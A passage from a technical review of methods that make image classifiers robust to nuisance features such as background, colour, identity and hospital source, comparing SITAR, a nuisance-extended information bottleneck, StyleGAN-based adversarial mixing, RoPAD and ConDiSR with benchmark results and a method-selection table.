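In their tests on photographs, Pal and colleagues first removed every counterexample from the training set. In the blond hair task, all the blond people in training were women and all the others were men. Worst-case accuracy rose from 27.5% with plain training to 58.9%. For land and water birds on matching backgrounds, it rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the background, which is spread over the whole picture and hard to capture in a few entries.

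With a pretrained ResNet-50 and the standard training sets, which contain some counterexamples, SITAR reached 87.3% worst-case accuracy on the birds, compared with 72.6% for plain training. But it lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.1%. A simpler method that trains a second time, with extra weight on the images misclassified the first time, reached 86.7% worst-case accuracy. In these experiments the researchers selected models by worst-case accuracy on validation images, which requires nuisance labels for those images.

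SITAR needs a different check from removal because a probe should still find colour in its code. A team has to change the nuisance and see whether the predictions change. SITAR also does not help a team that wants to share codes without revealing, say, a patient's sex. Unlike a removal penalty, however, its noise trains the predictor on codes somewhat outside the range that the training images produce. This may help with new nuisance values if the encoder represents them along the same entries.

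### Keeping every useful signal

The nuisance-extended information bottleneck addresses the problem of over-invariance described earlier. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, maximise

*I(e1; y)* − β *I(e1; x)* − *I(e2; y)* + α *I(x; e1, e2)*.

The first two terms train a small task code that predicts the label. The last two require the task and nuisance codes to describe the whole image together, and the nuisance code to contain no information about the label. Any feature that helps identify the object must then go into the task code, even if the classifier could fit the training set without it.

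One adversary predicts the label from *e2*, and the encoder learns to make that prediction assign equal probability to every class. Another adversary compares the codes with random vectors whose entries are all independent, which tests separation more strictly than squared error does. The method needs no nuisance labels.

Jeong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They tested the classifiers on copies of these sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, that were absent from training. The table gives error rates. AugMix and PixMix are augmentation methods, and PixMix also uses an outside collection of patterns.

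| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 6.1% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| AugMix | 6.5% | 15.1% | 39.0% |
| PixMix | 5.4% | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 5.0% | 12.3% | 35.8% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck and PixMix | 4.7% | 8.1% | 28.8% |

The bottleneck did better than one augmentation method and worse than the other, but combining it with PixMix gave the lowest error in every column. This is some of the better evidence that adding a nuisance code to augmentation can improve results on unseen kinds of nuisance.

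The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With the larger of two networks, the corruption error fell from 58.6% to 57.5%, and the error on sketches fell from 76.5% to 74.4%. On images where the researchers had replaced the background with a random one, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.8%.

The supporting proof shows that the task code keeps all the label information in a corrupted image if the image's two codes are independent, together describe the image completely, and leave no label information in *e2*. As with the other penalties, training enforces these conditions only on the training images. The objective also keeps every feature that predicts the label, including a background or colour that predicts it only in the training set. It is therefore better suited to new nuisance values and new kinds of nuisance than to a correlation shift.

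The nuisance code in this design can also help detect unfamiliar images. Training gives it a known distribution, so an unusually large code suggests an image unlike the training set. On a benchmark for this task, adding this signal helped raise the average AUROC to 87.2%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method. A team could use the signal to send doubtful images to a person.

### Augmentation from a separated code

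*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Cemgil and colleagues, 2019) uses separation to make training images instead of features. The method starts with StyleGAN, an image generator whose code has coarse entries that control properties such as pose and fine entries that mostly control colour. It keeps the coarse entries of a face, takes the fine entries from other faces and searches for the combination that the classifier gets most wrong. The classifier then trains on the resulting image with the original label.

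In one example, changing only such details took a classifier from 99% sure that a face was not smiling to 99% sure that it was. The approach imitates changes that no simple program can make, such as different make-up. But someone has to decide which entries the label does not depend on, and fine entries, a reasonable choice for smiling, would be a bad one for hair colour. The generator can also produce only the kinds of variation it has learned.

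### New faces and new hospitals

The adversarial two-code method shows its clearest practical gain in fake-face detection, where a face-recognition system has to reject someone who holds up a printed photograph or wears a mask. Identity, pose and background are nuisances in this task, and some are hard to label. *RoPAD* (Jaiswal, Xia and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a convolutional network and compared the result with the same network trained without the method.

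One of their datasets, GCT1, contains about 400 people and seven kinds of fake, and no person appears in both training and testing. The plain network accepted 28.7% of the 94 fakes in the test set (about 27), while the two-code version accepted 4.2% (about 4). The two-code version wrongly rejected 1.0% of real faces, compared with 0.5% for the plain network. Part of the difference between the networks may come from the threshold each used to separate real from fake. When the researchers set the thresholds so that both kinds of error were equally common, the error rate was 7.4% for the plain network and 1.8% for the two-code version. On another dataset, MSU MFSD, these rates were 7.2% and 1.7%.

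These are large improvements, but the only unseen nuisance values in GCT1 were new people and whatever else varied with them. All seven kinds of fake occurred in training, so the result doesn't show whether the method works on a new type of mask. Jaiswal and colleagues also didn't test the decoder without the adversaries, a setup that had produced most of the effect on lighting in face photographs.

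Medical images from new hospitals are a harder case, because scanners and staining methods differ and teams often can't pool their data. Pal and colleagues trained SITAR to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from two others. SITAR's accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for the plain baseline, a difference smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

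Privacy and logistics can leave a team with images from only one source. *ConDiSR* (Matsun, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for this situation. The classifier needs only class labels, whereas many earlier single-source disentanglement methods relied on outlines of organs or lesions, which contain much more information. It separates the encoder's feature channels with a contrastive loss instead of an adversary, and uses reconstruction to control what the style part contains. Matsun and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier single-source methods whichever source they used for training, and that its results varied less.

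### Which option to try first

The middle column of the table gives the cheaper option, which also serves as the baseline for the one on the right.

| What the team has | Try first | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A program that can imitate the expected change, such as blur or rotation | Augmentation | An adversary that predicts the recorded settings |
| CLIP or a similar encoder, and classes that are easy to name | The encoder without fine-tuning, or with trained prompts only | Prompt disentanglement |
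| Such an encoder, but specialised images on which it does badly | Plain fine-tuning, with captioned pictures mixed in if possible | Prompt disentanglement if there are several domains, otherwise CLIP-DCA |
| Several labelled domains and an ordinary pretrained network | Plain fine-tuning, with one domain held out for tuning | A domain adversary or newer invariance method, if it wins on the tuning domain |
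| One domain and no nuisance labels | Augmentation | The nuisance-extended bottleneck, or ConDiSR for medical images |
| Many small nuisances without labels, such as identity and background | A plain baseline trained on more varied images | The two-code method, tested with and without its adversaries |
| A labelled nuisance correlated with the class, and some counterexamples | More varied counterexamples | A penalty within each label |
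| A nuisance correlated with the class, and no counterexamples | Collecting even a few counterexamples | SITAR, if one or a few entries of the code clearly control the nuisance |
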